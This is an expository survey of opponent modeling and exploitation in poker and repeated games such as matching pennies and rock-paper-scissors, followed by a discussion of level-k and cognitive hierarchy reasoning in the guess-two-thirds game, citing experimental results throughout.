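In poker, the opponent's cards also often stay hidden. Ganzfried and Sun give an example in which the opponent holds a king or a jack, the player always holds a queen, and the opponent bets either $10 or $1. If the player folds to a $10 bet, they never learn whether the opponent had a king or was bluffing with a jack, so they don't know which count to increase. Ganzfried and Sun found the first exact way to update the estimate in games of this kind, but it assumes the opponent's strategy stays the same.

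Real opponents change how they play, and they can show a misleading pattern by accident or on purpose. Someone who gets poor cards for an hour will look timid, and may start bluffing more after realising how they look.

Small errors in a program's model of its opponent change the expected payoff only slightly, and using a model of the wrong opponent is a larger danger. If an opponent has N actions, no payoff is larger than B, and every estimated probability is within δ of the truth, then the expected payoff is off by at most B × N × δ. In rock-paper-scissors, an error of 0.01 in each probability changes the expected payoff by at most 0.03 points per round.

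### Restricted Nash response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured that danger in two-player limit hold'em. They recorded seven poker programs, typically for 5 million hands each, and modeled each one from how often it took each action. They then calculated a best response to each model and played it against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium program.

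Each best response beat its target program and lost to most of the others. One target, A60, was so weak that the best response to it won by 2,170 thousandths of a small bet per hand. (The small bet is the fixed bet in the first two rounds. Folding every hand loses 750 on this scale, as it does on the mbb scale.) The near-equilibrium program beat A60 by 93, but the best responses to the six other programs all lost to A60, by between 48 and 557.

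Restricted Nash response is Johanson and colleagues' way of building doubt about the model into the calculation. At the start of each hand, the opponent must follow the model with probability p and is otherwise free to play anything. The player can't see which of these has happened. Solving this altered game gives a strategy x that maximises

p × u(x, model) + (1 − p) × (the lowest u(x, y) over all possible y).

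Setting p to 0 gives equilibrium play, and setting it to 1 gives a full best response. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the solution is to play each move equally often if p is below 2/3, rock a third of the time and paper two-thirds if p is between 2/3 and 8/9, and always paper if p is above 8/9.

Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with a worst case at least as good as x's can win more than x against the model. Such a strategy would score higher than x on the formula, but x has the maximum score. They also found that giving up a small amount of winnings against the model often made a strategy much less exploitable, as happens when the rock-paper-scissors player drops scissors.

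For the main test, they chose p so that each response would lose about 100 per hand in the worst case, calculated in a simplified version of the game. The table shows how much each approach won from each target in the full game, again in thousandths of a small bet per hand.

| Target program | Near-equilibrium play | Restricted Nash response | Full best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 93 | 582 | 2,170 |
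| A80 | 41 | 293 | 1,048 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 234 | 330 |
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 85 | 137 |
| S1399 | 68 | 112 | 118 |
| S1239 | 70 | 111 | 106 |
| S2298 | 17 | 31 | 33 |

Exploiting A60 and A80, which were failed experiments, was very profitable. Against the other five programs, which were serious attempts at near-equilibrium play, restricted Nash response won between 14 and 111 more than near-equilibrium play did. S2298 had so few weaknesses these methods could exploit that even the full best response won only 16 more than near-equilibrium play.

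Knowing the opponent's identity mattered a great deal. Averaged over all opponents, the near-equilibrium program won 56 per hand. The seven restricted responses averaged between 43 and 78, and three of them did worse than the near-equilibrium program.

Johanson and colleagues also tried a program that began each match with four ready-made responses and shifted toward whichever was doing best. When the four were restricted Nash responses, the program won more than near-equilibrium play in 1,000-hand matches against two competition programs that it had no model of. It did poorly when they were full best responses.

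This is encouraging for exploitation, but preparing the responses took a lot of data. Five million hands is about 40 times the length of the Libratus match. The target programs played those hands against an opponent that called and raised at random, because this produced the widest range of situations. Johanson and colleagues could still get reasonable responses from 1 million hands, but even that is more than any professional would be willing to play.

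Ganzfried and Sun object that the method is too pessimistic because it assumes that an opponent who departs from the model will find the most damaging reply. They think it makes more sense for a player who is fairly confident in the model to prepare for opponents who differ from it slightly.

### Safe exploitation

Restricted Nash response limits how much a program can lose but still lets it fall below what equilibrium play guarantees. Ganzfried and Sandholm conjectured that any exploitation carries this risk, then disproved the conjecture in 2015. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, explain how their method works.

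The program risks only what the opponent has already given away. An opponent gives something away, which Ganzfried and Sandholm call a gift, by making a move that does worse than necessary against equilibrium play. The program keeps an account, k, which starts at zero. Before each round, it calculates the best response to its model and how exploitable that response is. If the exploitability is no greater than k, the program plays the best response. Otherwise it plays an equilibrium strategy. After the round,

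new k = old k + u(the program's strategy, the opponent's action) − v,

where v is the value of the game. The calculation uses the average payoff of the program's mixed strategy, so a lucky win with the equal mix doesn't count as a gift. In poker, the opponent's single action doesn't reveal their whole strategy, so the program assumes the most damaging strategy that fits what it saw.

The player who favors rock never gives a gift, because rock, paper and scissors all earn zero on average against the equal mix. So k stays at zero, and the program can never exploit the bias.

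If the game also includes the fourth move, which loses to the other three, the opponent may sometimes play it. The first time this happens, k rises to 1, which is enough to cover a loss from playing paper in the next round. If the opponent then plays rock, k rises to 2 and the program can continue playing paper. If the opponent plays scissors, k falls to zero and the program returns to the equal mix until the opponent plays the fourth move again. Over the whole match, the program's expected payoff is still at least the value of the game, even if its model of the opponent is completely wrong.

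Poker players make many mistakes that count as gifts, but the original method requires an exact equilibrium, which nobody has calculated for full no-limit hold'em. Jeary and Turrini adapted the method to approximate equilibria by weakening its guarantee. Their version ensures only that the program's expected result is no worse than its starting strategy's worst case. They tested it on simplified forms of poker.

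### AlphaExploitem and StratFormer

In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a neural network to adjust its play to an opponent's earlier hands. They trained it against other versions of itself and a set of scripted weak players, in sessions of 100 hands. The games were two small forms of poker, Leduc hold'em and the even smaller Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards.

Murgoci and colleagues tested the program against the scripted players it had trained with and against new ones. They also tested the same network with the earlier hands hidden. The table gives average winnings in big blinds per hand (1 big blind is 1,000 mbb). The last column is the average that a player with perfect knowledge of each opponent could win.

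| Game and opponents | Equilibrium play | AlphaExploitem, earlier hands hidden | AlphaExploitem | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, familiar | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |
| Kuhn, familiar | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

In Leduc hold'em, equilibrium play won a little over a quarter of the maximum possible amount, and AlphaExploitem won 60% to 72%. Without access to the earlier hands, AlphaExploitem did no better than equilibrium play against new opponents, so its advantage came from using those hands. It lost slightly against an equilibrium strategy.

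The scripted players were very weak, though. One raised 95% of the time whatever cards it held, and another folded 95% of the time when it could. None of them adapted, so the experiment can't show how long the advantage would last against an opponent who did.

The opponents in *StratFormer* had subtler faults. The researchers created 12 of them by making an equilibrium strategy for Leduc hold'em call, fold or raise too often, but only in situations where the equilibrium already mixes between actions. Such changes should lose nothing against an equilibrium player, for the same reason that playing too much rock loses nothing against the equal mix. Equilibrium play did roughly break even against these opponents, with results between −0.047 and +0.041 big blinds per hand, so safe exploitation would have had almost no gifts to work with.

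Against 12 opponents, StratFormer won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than equilibrium play did, but most of this gain came from the most reckless raiser. It gained 0.821 against that opponent and an average of 0.041 against the other 11.

StratFormer did worse than equilibrium play against four of the 12 opponents. The largest shortfall, 0.171, came against an opponent that called somewhat too often. The researchers suspect that StratFormer bluffed too much against a player who rarely folded. They conclude that the program modeled its opponents well but didn't always choose a good response.

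StratFormer also did 0.050 worse than equilibrium play against an opponent that played the equilibrium. In a shorter test, a version trained only to find best responses did 0.101 worse against that opponent and gained about the same amount from the weak opponents. This fits the earlier finding that a program can often reduce its risk a lot while giving up little profit.

### A match against two professionals

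AlphaExploitem, StratFormer and the seven-program tournament involved no human players. But the University of Alberta group tried exploitation on people in 2007, when its program Polaris played four 500-hand sessions of limit hold'em against the professionals Phil Laak and Ali Eslami. Polaris played both men at once with the same cards, to reduce the effect of luck.

The researchers had ten versions of Polaris to choose from, including near-equilibrium strategies and restricted Nash responses. They began with a near-equilibrium version, which finished $70 ahead, close enough to count as a tie. Next they tried an unusually aggressive version, and it won $925.

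That night, the researchers used the 1,000 hands played so far to predict which three versions would do best against each man. In the third session, another program chose among those three during play. This session made the most use of the professionals' own habits, and Polaris lost $820. For the last session, the researchers went back to the near-equilibrium version, which lost $570.

These results are very weak evidence about whether exploitation works. Polaris finished $395 behind overall, or about 0.01 small bets per hand, which was within the margin for a tie. Johanson and colleagues estimate that a player with a true advantage of that size would typically need more than a million hands to be 95% sure of finishing ahead. Using the same cards for both men helps, but not enough to make up for such a short match. Johanson also reports that a later analysis, designed to remove some of the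 luck, suggested that Polaris had outplayed the professionals.

### Are Brown and Sandholm's objections still good ones?

Brown and Sandholm rejected exploitation in 2019 because it needed too many hands and because an opponent could change strategy at any moment. They acknowledged that some restricted methods avoid the second problem.

One reply to the first objection is that a program can do most of its learning before the match. The Alberta program adapted within 1,000 hands because it only had to choose among four prepared responses, and AlphaExploitem adapted within 100-hand sessions because it had practised against many weak styles. Both still depend on the new opponent resembling the ones they prepared for. The Alberta test covered only two unfamiliar programs, and AlphaExploitem's games are tiny compared with no-limit hold'em. Brown and Sandholm's claim was about larger games, so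 AlphaExploitem's results don't contradict it.

Restricted Nash response can limit a program's possible loss to a counter-attack, and safe exploitation can remove that loss in expectation. But even a limited loss can be too large for the extra profit. Against S2298, restricted Nash response won 14 more per hand than near-equilibrium play but risked a worst-case loss of about 100. If S2298 had switched to the most damaging reply in more than about an eighth of hands, near-equilibrium play would have been better. Against A60, the extra profit was 489, which easily justified the same risk.

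Brown and Sandholm's choice therefore looks sensible for a match against top professionals. Libratus was already winning heavily without exploitation, and its opponents could have punished a bad prediction. Exploitation makes much more sense against weak players who don't adapt. It is unclear how much a program could gain by exploiting strong human players, because the only human evidence here is a few thousand hands from 2007.

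### When people exploit the program

People have found ways to beat strong programs that weren't designed to exploit their opponents, including the self-play programs for StarCraft II and Dota 2. In Go, a strong amateur named Kellin Pelrine beat a leading program in 14 of 15 games in 2023 by using a weakness that another program had discovered.

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so an equilibrium strategy would be safe against this. But training a program toward equilibrium doesn't mean it gets there, and Go is too large for anyone to calculate a program's exploitability exactly. A program can beat every champion it plays and still have a serious weakness that none of them thought to test.

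A fixed program also gives people the repeated trials that poker programs lack when they try to model people. It doesn't adapt when somebody tests it, so a player can try one plan after another and keep using whatever works. But Pim Niemeijer had the same opportunity against the Stratego program Ataraxos and still lost heavily.

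## Can programs predict and beat people in simple repeated games?

Very little of the poker evidence on exploitation involves human opponents, but researchers have tested prediction on people in simpler games. In matching pennies and ordinary rock-paper-scissors, equilibrium play gains nothing from an opponent's mistakes, so a program can win steadily only by exploiting a pattern in its opponent's choices. Programs usually win, typically by 6 to 13 points per 100 rounds.

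### Poe's schoolboy

In Edgar Allan Poe's "The Purloined Letter", an eight-year-old wins all the marbles in his school at "even and odd", a game equivalent to matching pennies. One player hides some marbles in his hand, and the other guesses whether the number is even or odd, winning a marble if he is right and losing one if he is wrong.

The boy wins by judging how clever each opponent is. Suppose an opponent has just won with an even number. The boy expects a simpleton to switch to odd, so he guesses odd. He expects a slightly cleverer opponent to think of switching, decide that this is too obvious and stay with even, so he guesses even. In level-k terms, he works out the opponent's level and reasons one level higher.

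Eliaz and Rubinstein (2011), in *Edgar Allan Poe's riddle*, had New York University students play the game in 55 pairs. In each round, a "misleader" chose 0 or 1 and a "guesser" tried to name the same number. Each pair played 24 rounds, and each win paid 50 cents. The guessers won 52.6% of the rounds. By chance alone, they would win at least that many about 3% of the time.

The advantage was not very robust. When Eliaz and Rubinstein removed the labels and told one player to match and the other to differ, the matching player won 54.2% of rounds when moving second and 52.1% when moving first. When they kept the labels but made the guesser go first, the guesser won only 48.6%. Across all four versions, the matching player won 52%.

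The misleaders also had a habit that the guessers mostly failed to use. They repeated their previous choice 57.7% of the time after losing a round and 51.8% of the time after winning one. Suppose a program always guessed that the misleader would repeat, and the misleaders kept to these rates. The program's share of wins, f, would settle where

f = 0.577f + 0.518(1 − f),

which gives f = 0.55. The human guessers therefore got about half of the gain available from one very simple rule. They also barely improved with practice, winning an average of 6.2 of the first 12 rounds and 6.4 of the last 12.

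A small advantage in each round can become a larger one over a long match. If a guesser wins 52.6% of rounds and the match goes to whoever first leads by eight points, the guesser will win about 70% of matches.

### Two machines at Bell Labs

In the 1950s David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, each built a machine that played matching pennies against their colleagues at Bell Labs. The machines used relays, a type of electrical switch, as memory. Hagelbarger's *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956) describes his machine as a step toward computers that could adjust to telephone customers' changing needs.

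*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) explains how both machines worked. Hagelbarger's machine recorded three facts: whether it won or lost the play before last, whether it then repeated its choice or switched, and whether it won or lost the last play. For each of the eight possible combinations, it had a counter that went up by one when repeating would have won and down by one when switching would have won. Each counter stopped at +3 and −3, so a few new results could overturn any amount of old evidence.

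The machine also recorded whether it had won or lost its last two plays in each situation. If it had won both, it followed the counter. If it had won one, it followed the counter with probability 3/4. If it had lost both, it returned to equilibrium play by choosing at random.

Shannon's version needed about half as many relays. It kept track of the same three facts, but about the human player, and recorded only what the person had done the last two times each situation came up. If the person had repeated their previous choice both times, or switched both times, the machine predicted they would do the same again. Otherwise it chose at random. For example, suppose a person wins, switches to heads and loses. If they switched again the last two times they won, switched and lost, the machine predicts tails and shows tails.

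In a passage of his 1953 memo reproduced in LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, Shannon wrote that his machine was closer to Poe's method than to that of John von Neumann, a founder of game theory. But unlike Poe's boy, who reasons about how his opponents think, the machine just counts what they do.

*Beating humans in a penny-matching game* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 plays. That is only 53.3%, but over so many plays it is more than six standard errors above 50%.

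The Bell Labs researchers also connected the two machines to each other for several thousand plays, and Shannon's won about 55 to 45. Shannon's machine needed time to collect evidence. When Breazu and colleagues simulated ten matches, it was behind in three after 50 plays but ahead in all ten after 200, by an average of 113 to 87. The result also shows that a machine that responds to patterns can create patterns of its own, which another machine can exploit.

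### Modern programs against human players

Tian and colleagues tested their own matching-pennies program on 30 volunteers. Each person played 150 rounds against the program and 150 against an opponent that chose at random, without knowing the two were different. The random opponent roughly broke even, while the program beat 27 of the 30 people.

A program needs only a small advantage in each round to beat 90% of people over 150 rounds. If it had the same chance of winning every round against everybody, that chance would need to be only about 55%.

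The program is based on a version of the level-k model in which level-0 players expect the opponent to repeat the opponent's last choice. Because there are only two choices, the levels soon repeat, which leaves four rules a person might follow: copy the program's last choice, do the opposite of it, repeat their own last choice, or do the opposite of that. During the match, the program estimates how likely the person is to change rules after a win and after a loss.

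This success isn't good evidence that the volunteers were reasoning in levels. They won a round by matching the program's choice, so copying that choice in the next round meant repeating their own after a win and switching after a loss. At every level, the model predicts either a repeat or a switch. It bases that prediction on the kind of information Shannon's machine used without any theory of reasoning.

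In *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) had 52 students at Zhejiang University each play 300 rounds for money against a program that combined several predictors. The simplest predicted a student's next move from what they had most often played after their last move. The next used the last two moves, and so on, up to five moves for 41 of the students and ten for the other 11. Before each round, the program chose the predictor that had scored best over the last five rounds, or the last ten in the larger version.

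On average, the five-predictor version won 37 more rounds than it lost, and the ten-predictor version won 36 more. Wang and colleagues report that the program beat more than 95% of the students. In its most one-sided match, it won 198 rounds, drew 55 and lost 47.

The students differed a lot in how predictable they were. If the program had the same advantage over every student, luck alone would have given its scores a standard deviation of about 14. The actual standard deviation among the 41 students was 33.

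The best predictor also varied from person to person, which was the reason for combining them. But the combination may not have helped. In the rounds the 11 students played, a predictor using only the last four moves would have averaged 48, compared with 36 for the program that switched between predictors. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the four-move predictor was chosen in hindsight as the best of ten, and the students might have played differently against it. Predictors that used the last eight or nine moves averaged less than 10. There are 6,561 possible sequences of eight moves, so most never come up in a 300-round match, let alone often enough to reveal a habit.

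### Training an adversary on a model of people

In matching pennies, a program can only respond to what a person does. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) steered people's choices with programs that also control what the person experiences.

Researchers first trained a neural network to imitate 484 people who had chosen repeatedly between two options. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer this imitation, because training it on real people would have taken far too many rounds. Finally, they tested the adversary on 157 new people.

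Each person repeatedly chose between two squares and earned a cent whenever the chosen square carried a reward. The adversary placed the rewards before each choice to try to make people prefer one square, the target. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square during the task, so it couldn't make the target pay better overall. People still chose the target 70% of the time.

The adversary did this by rewarding the target early, until the person was choosing it regularly, and then using up the other square's rewards in rounds when the person was unlikely to pick that square. When the person tried the other square, found nothing and seemed likely to go back to the target, the adversary put a reward on the other square.

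Training the adversary on a model of people made a large difference. In simulations against the imitation of human players, it steered 76% of choices to the target, compared with only 58% for an adversary trained to steer a standard learning algorithm.

These results measure influence over people's choices, not success in beating them. The task was not zero-sum, so people could favour the target without earning less. A program that controls the rewards also has much more power than an opponent in matching pennies.

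In another of the experiments, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary chose the order of the symbols without seeing people's responses or using any other information about them, and could not change how many of each symbol appeared. The 139 people who faced it made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 trials, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the symbols in random order.

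In the third experiment, a person could send up to 20 units of money to a program in each of ten rounds. The experimenters tripled the amount, and the program decided how much to return. A program trained to maximise its own earnings returned a lot at first, reduced the payments once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. Playing against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a program that returned random amounts.

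*Attractor Inversion*, a later paper, analyses the first two tasks using much smaller neural networks, which are easier to inspect. It concludes that the adversary changes a person's overall tendency to favour one option instead of influencing each choice separately. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) uses similar tasks to test language models, not people.

### How people can defend themselves

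Players can choose each option with equal probability by flipping a coin in matching pennies or rolling a die in rock-paper-scissors, and no predictor can beat this strategy on average. The programs' winnings therefore depend on people making choices in their heads.

A person who knows how a predictor works can also do better than break even. If a player has done the same thing the last two times a situation came up, Shannon's machine predicts they will do it again. The player can beat it by repeating their previous choice twice, then switching twice, and so on, in each situation. After two repeats, the machine predicts another repeat, so switching always wins. The next time, the machine has one repeat and one switch on record, so it guesses at random and the second switch wins half the time. The machine then predicts a third switch, so repeating wins. This plan wins 75% of plays, but the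 player has to keep track of eight separate histories.

People who have to work out a program's rule themselves seem to find learning programs hard to beat. *Evaluating Models of Human Behavior* tested people against three automated defences: a fixed strategy, a random mix based on game theory, and a learning algorithm that adapted during play. People had the most trouble with the learning algorithm, followed by the random mix. The algorithm's ability to adapt made it harder to beat in this test, although in principle an opponent can exploit an adaptive algorithm by misleading it.

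In the other experiments, three of the 30 volunteers avoided losing to the matching-pennies program, and one rock-paper-scissors player finished four points ahead. With this many players, though, luck alone would produce a few such results.

### How large is the advantage, and where does it come from?

The table puts the contests on the same scale, with a win worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The last column shows how long a match must be before the average lead is two standard errors above zero, which is roughly when the lead becomes hard to explain as luck.

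| Predictor | Opponents | Rounds | Average lead per 100 rounds | Rounds to stand out from luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human guessers | 55 people | 24 each | 5 | 1,500 |
| Hagelbarger's machine | Bell Labs colleagues | 9,795 in total | 6.5 | 930 |
| Tian and colleagues' program | 30 people | 150 each | About 10 (estimated from 27 wins in 30) | 400 |
| Wang and colleagues, five predictors | 41 people | 300 each | 12.5 | 170 |
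| Wang and colleagues, ten predictors | 11 people | 300 each | 12 | 190 |

The programs have a clear advantage over people as a group, but their advantage over any one person often takes hundreds of rounds to show. It shows sooner against the most predictable people. The student who lost 198 rounds and won 47 was losing 50 points per 100 rounds, and a lead that large would stand out within about a dozen rounds.

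It is harder to tell how much of the advantage comes from habits that most people share. In matching pennies, shared habits might explain nearly all of it. A guesser who always predicts that the misleader will repeat their last choice needs to remember only that choice, and would succeed an estimated 55% of the time, as often as the programs did.

However, a program can't safely assume in advance which habit it will meet, though it can find out by keeping its own count of an opponent's moves. Eliaz and Rubinstein note that earlier psychological studies had found the opposite bias, with people switching too often when they tried to be random. Reactions to winning and losing also vary. According to *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits*, the pattern that researchers have studied most in rock-paper-scissors is to repeat after a win and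 switch after a loss. The misleaders instead repeated more often after a loss than after a win. When other students played the same role without the label, they repeated 63% of the time after a win and 50% after a loss.

In rock-paper-scissors, exploiting people's best-known shared habit, choosing rock too often, gains fairly little. The Zhejiang students chose rock only slightly too often, about 107 times in 300 rounds, against 97 for scissors and 96 for paper. If they hadn't reacted, always playing paper would have won about 10 more rounds than it lost, roughly a quarter of what the program gained. The program started each match with no data about people, so it learned only from its current opponent. Even so, much of what it learned could have been habits that most of the students shared.

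One could separate the two by building a predictor from 51 of the students and testing it on the remaining one, with and without access to that student's earlier rounds. This would not require a new experiment, because Wang and colleagues published the data for all 52 students.

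## How do people play the guess-two-thirds-of-the-average game?

In the guessing game, each further step of reasoning leads to a lower number, so a guess is a better measure of how far ahead a player thought than a choice in matching pennies, where each step just flips the answer. People's first guesses tend to cluster around the numbers that one or two steps would produce. Some players may be able to go further but stop after two steps because they expect everybody else to stop after one.

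### The rules and the equilibrium

Players in a p-beauty contest each guess a number from 0 to 100. The guess closest to p times the average wins, where p is usually two-thirds, and players who tie share the prize.

Even if everybody picked 100, the target would be only 66.7, so picking 66.7 is always at least as good as picking anything higher. If everyone realises this, nobody picks a number above 66.7, and the target can't exceed 44.4. If everyone realises that too, the limit falls to 29.6, then 19.8, and after n rounds of elimination it is

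100 × (2/3)^n.

Twelve rounds bring the limit below 1, and zero is the only number that survives every round.

The first round of elimination requires only that a player understand the rules. The second requires believing that the other players understand the rules, the third requires believing that the others believe this about each other, and so on. A player who can follow the whole argument may still doubt that everyone else will.

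A quicker proof that zero is the only equilibrium starts with the highest number, h, that anyone might pick in an equilibrium. If h is above zero, the target must be below h, because the average can't be above h. Whoever picks h could then improve their chances by going lower, which can't happen in an equilibrium, so h must be zero.

Level-k players also multiply by two-thirds at each step, but they start from 50 instead of 100, so their guesses are 33.3, 22.2, 14.8 and so on. If guesses cluster near 33 and 22, people are probably starting from 50.

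### Nagel's experiment

*Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) reports one of the first experiments on the game. Nagel seated 15 to 18 people far apart in a classroom and had them play four rounds, with a prize of 20 Deutschmarks (about $13) for the winner of each. The value of p varied between sessions. The table compares the average first-round guess, made before anyone had seen how the others played, with the guesses that level 1 and level 2 players would make.

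| p | People | Level 1 | Level 2 | Average first guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 48 | 25 | 12.5 | 27.05 |
| 2/3 | 67 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 36.73 |
| 4/3 | 51 | 66.7 | 88.9 | 60.12 |

Nobody chose zero when the target was 1/2 or 2/3 of the average, and only 6% chose a number below 10. When the target was 2/3 of the average, only 10% chose a number above 67, which can never be the best choice.

To see whether the guesses clustered at the levels, Nagel set a range around each level. For p = 2/3, guesses from 30 to 37 counted as level 1 and guesses from 20 to 25 as level 2. Almost half of all guesses fell in these two ranges, which together contain 14 of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100. The share was about the same for p = 1/2. In total, 6–10% of guesses were at level 3 or above.

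The sessions with p = 4/3 help distinguish level-k reasoning from elimination. When p is above 1, elimination can't rule out any number, so it doesn't predict where guesses will cluster. Level-k reasoning predicts that people will start from 50 and move up, and most did choose numbers above 50.

About half of the guesses fit neither level 1 nor level 2. Some of the people who made them may have picked at random, and others may have started from a number other than 50. The first round alone can't separate these possibilities, and in later rounds people were also reacting to earlier results, which moved their guesses toward zero when p was below 1.

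### The Poisson cognitive hierarchy model

In the simplest level-k model, level-2 players oddly assume that nobody guesses at random, even though they have just imagined people doing so. The cognitive hierarchy model avoids this by having players expect a mixture of lower levels. In Camerer, Ho and Chong's version, from *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (2004), players who take at least one step of reasoning know the relative numbers of people at each lower level, but wrongly assume that everyone else takes fewer steps than they do.

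The model also needs to specify how many people take each number of steps. Camerer and his coauthors use a Poisson distribution, in which

share of people who take k steps = e^(−τ) × τ^k ÷ k!

The single parameter τ (tau) is the average number of steps. They chose this distribution because each extra step puts more strain on working memory. Under the formula, the number of people who take k steps is τ/k times the number who take k − 1, so high step counts quickly become rare.

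With τ = 1.5, about 22% of people take no steps and 33% take one. A person who takes two steps knows only about these two groups, which make up 40% and 60% of the people they have in mind. They therefore expect an average of

0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40,

and guess two-thirds of that, or 26.7. Repeating the calculation for higher steps gives the full prediction for a large group.

| Steps | Share of people | Average they expect | Their guess |
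|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | None | Random, averaging 50 |
| 1 | 33% | 50 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 40 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 35.9 | 23.9 |
| 4 or more | 7% | About 34 | About 23 |

The predicted average is 33.5, so the target is 22.3. Camerer and colleagues say the average in experiments is typically between 20 and 35.

In the simplest level-k model, each extra step of reasoning moves a player's guess closer to zero, no matter how far zero is from the actual target. In the cognitive hierarchy model, extra steps give a player a more accurate view of the other players, so guesses soon settle near 22.3.

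Camerer and colleagues estimated τ for 24 sets of guessing-game results and found an average of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. They chose each value to make the model match the average guess, so that match is not evidence for the model. Better evidence comes from 60 other games with very different rules, where the median estimate was 1.55 and half of the estimates fell between 0.98 and 2.21. But the guessing-game estimates ranged from 0 to 4.9, so a forecaster who assumed 1.5 for an unfamiliar group could be badly wrong.

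### Chief executives, fund managers and game theorists

Some of that variation comes from who is playing. The table shows results that Camerer and colleagues collected from groups playing with p = 2/3.

| Group | People | Average guess | Most common guess | Estimated τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 33 | 1.0 |
| 80-year-olds | 33 | 37.0 | 27 | 1.1 |
| US high-school students | 52 | 32.5 | 33 | 1.6 |
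| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 22 | 2.8 |
| Caltech students | 42 | 23.0 | 35 | 3.0 |
| Newspaper readers who entered a contest | 7,884 | 23.0 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 0 | 3.7 |

The chief executives guessed about as high as Nagel's participants did, and the portfolio managers guessed much lower. Both groups were small, but the difference is probably real, because the 90% confidence intervals for τ don't overlap (0.3 to 1.8 for the executives, 2.0 to 3.7 for the managers). Running a company doesn't seem to require much practice at this kind of reasoning, but managing a portfolio might, if Keynes was right about the stock market. Portfolio managers may also be more likely to have seen the game before.

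Guesses varied widely within each group, which the averages don't show. The model predicts that the most common guess would be 24 among the newspaper readers and 16 among the game theorists, but the actual figures were 1 and 0. The guesses in both groups were also about twice as spread out as the model predicts. Among the game theorists, for example, the standard deviation was 21.8, compared with a predicted 9.2. Many game theorists chose zero or close to it while others guessed much higher, so their average of 19.1 doesn't mean that a typical game theorist took three or four steps.

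These comparisons also can't show which groups reason better. Portfolio managers who play against each other may guess low because they expect the others to guess low.

### Can people reason further than they do?

A guess of 33 might come from someone who can't think past the first step, or from someone who has worked out that the equilibrium is zero but expects the others to average 50. With many players, it is impossible to tell from the guess alone which kind of person made it.

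The two-person version rules out the second explanation. If one player picks 20 and the other picks 50, the average is 35 and the target is 23.3, so 20 wins. The lower number always wins, because the average is halfway between the two numbers and the target is below the average. Zero therefore always wins, or ties with another zero. A player who understands this should choose zero whatever they believe about the other person.

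In *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?*, Grosskopf and Nagel (2007) had 132 first-year university students in Barcelona play this version. Only 13 of them chose zero in the first round, and 28 chose a number above 50. In earlier work, the same researchers had found that even economists at conferences tended to choose numbers well above zero.

Experience helped mainly when players could see what their partner had chosen. After nine rounds with this information, 25 of 34 students chose zero in the tenth, compared with 12 of 46 students who learned only whether they had won. Some students who chose zero were copying a partner who kept winning with it. One wrote in the last round that he wanted to see whether zero would work for him too.

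The students then moved to a game with 10 to 18 players, and those who had received feedback generally raised their guesses. Zero no longer guarantees a win in a larger group, so they had a good reason to guess higher. But when Grosskopf and Nagel ran the games in the opposite order, most students also raised their guesses on moving from the large group to the pair, where they had no good reason to. Both groups may have been treating the new game as a fresh start.

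Grosskopf and Nagel conclude that limited reasoning, more than doubt about other people's reasoning, explains the high guesses in large groups. Their experiment supports this only in part, because solving the two-person game requires a player to notice how strongly their own number affects the average, and this effect is tiny in a large group. Someone could miss this effect and still be capable of several steps of the usual reasoning. The result also counts against the cognitive hierarchy model, in which everybody who takes at least one step should choose zero against a single opponent. With τ = 1.5, 78% of people should choose zero, compared with the 10% who did in Barcelona.

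Other evidence shows that some people do stop by choice. Grosskopf and Nagel describe an analysis of the comments that newspaper readers sent in with their guesses. Almost half of the readers who commented explained that zero was the equilibrium, but 80% of those chose a higher number because they expected others to choose higher numbers too. Most of them still guessed below 10. Readers who send in comments are likely to be unusually interested in the problem, so the proportion of the general public who reason this way is probably much lower.

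In *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012) changed how sophisticated players thought their opponents were in the two-thirds game. Guesses depended heavily on these beliefs, so a person's guess can show a lower level of reasoning than they are capable of.

### Separating ability from belief

Alaoui and Penta (2017), in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, measured both limits in the same people. They used a simpler game, in which two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who names exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of at least 20 tokens, and if both name the same number, each gets 10 extra. The obvious choice for someone who ignores the other player is 20. A level 1 player names 19, a level 2 player names 18, and each further level names one less, down to 11.

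The students first played without any help. Then 80 of them received a short tutorial on how perfectly rational players would reason their way down to 11. It did not cover how people actually play. These students then played again against opponents who had not had the tutorial. A student who had stopped at 18 only because they expected the opponent to name 19 had no new reason to change, but one who had stopped because they couldn't see any further might now go lower.

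Alaoui and Penta had also divided the students into a stronger and a weaker group, either by subject (mathematics and science or humanities) or by test scores. Players knew which group their opponent came from. When students faced someone from their own group, the tutorial lowered their numbers by an average of 0.71 in the stronger group and 0.85 in the weaker one. Weaker students' numbers fell by 1.92 when they faced stronger students, while stronger students' numbers did not change significantly when they faced weaker ones.

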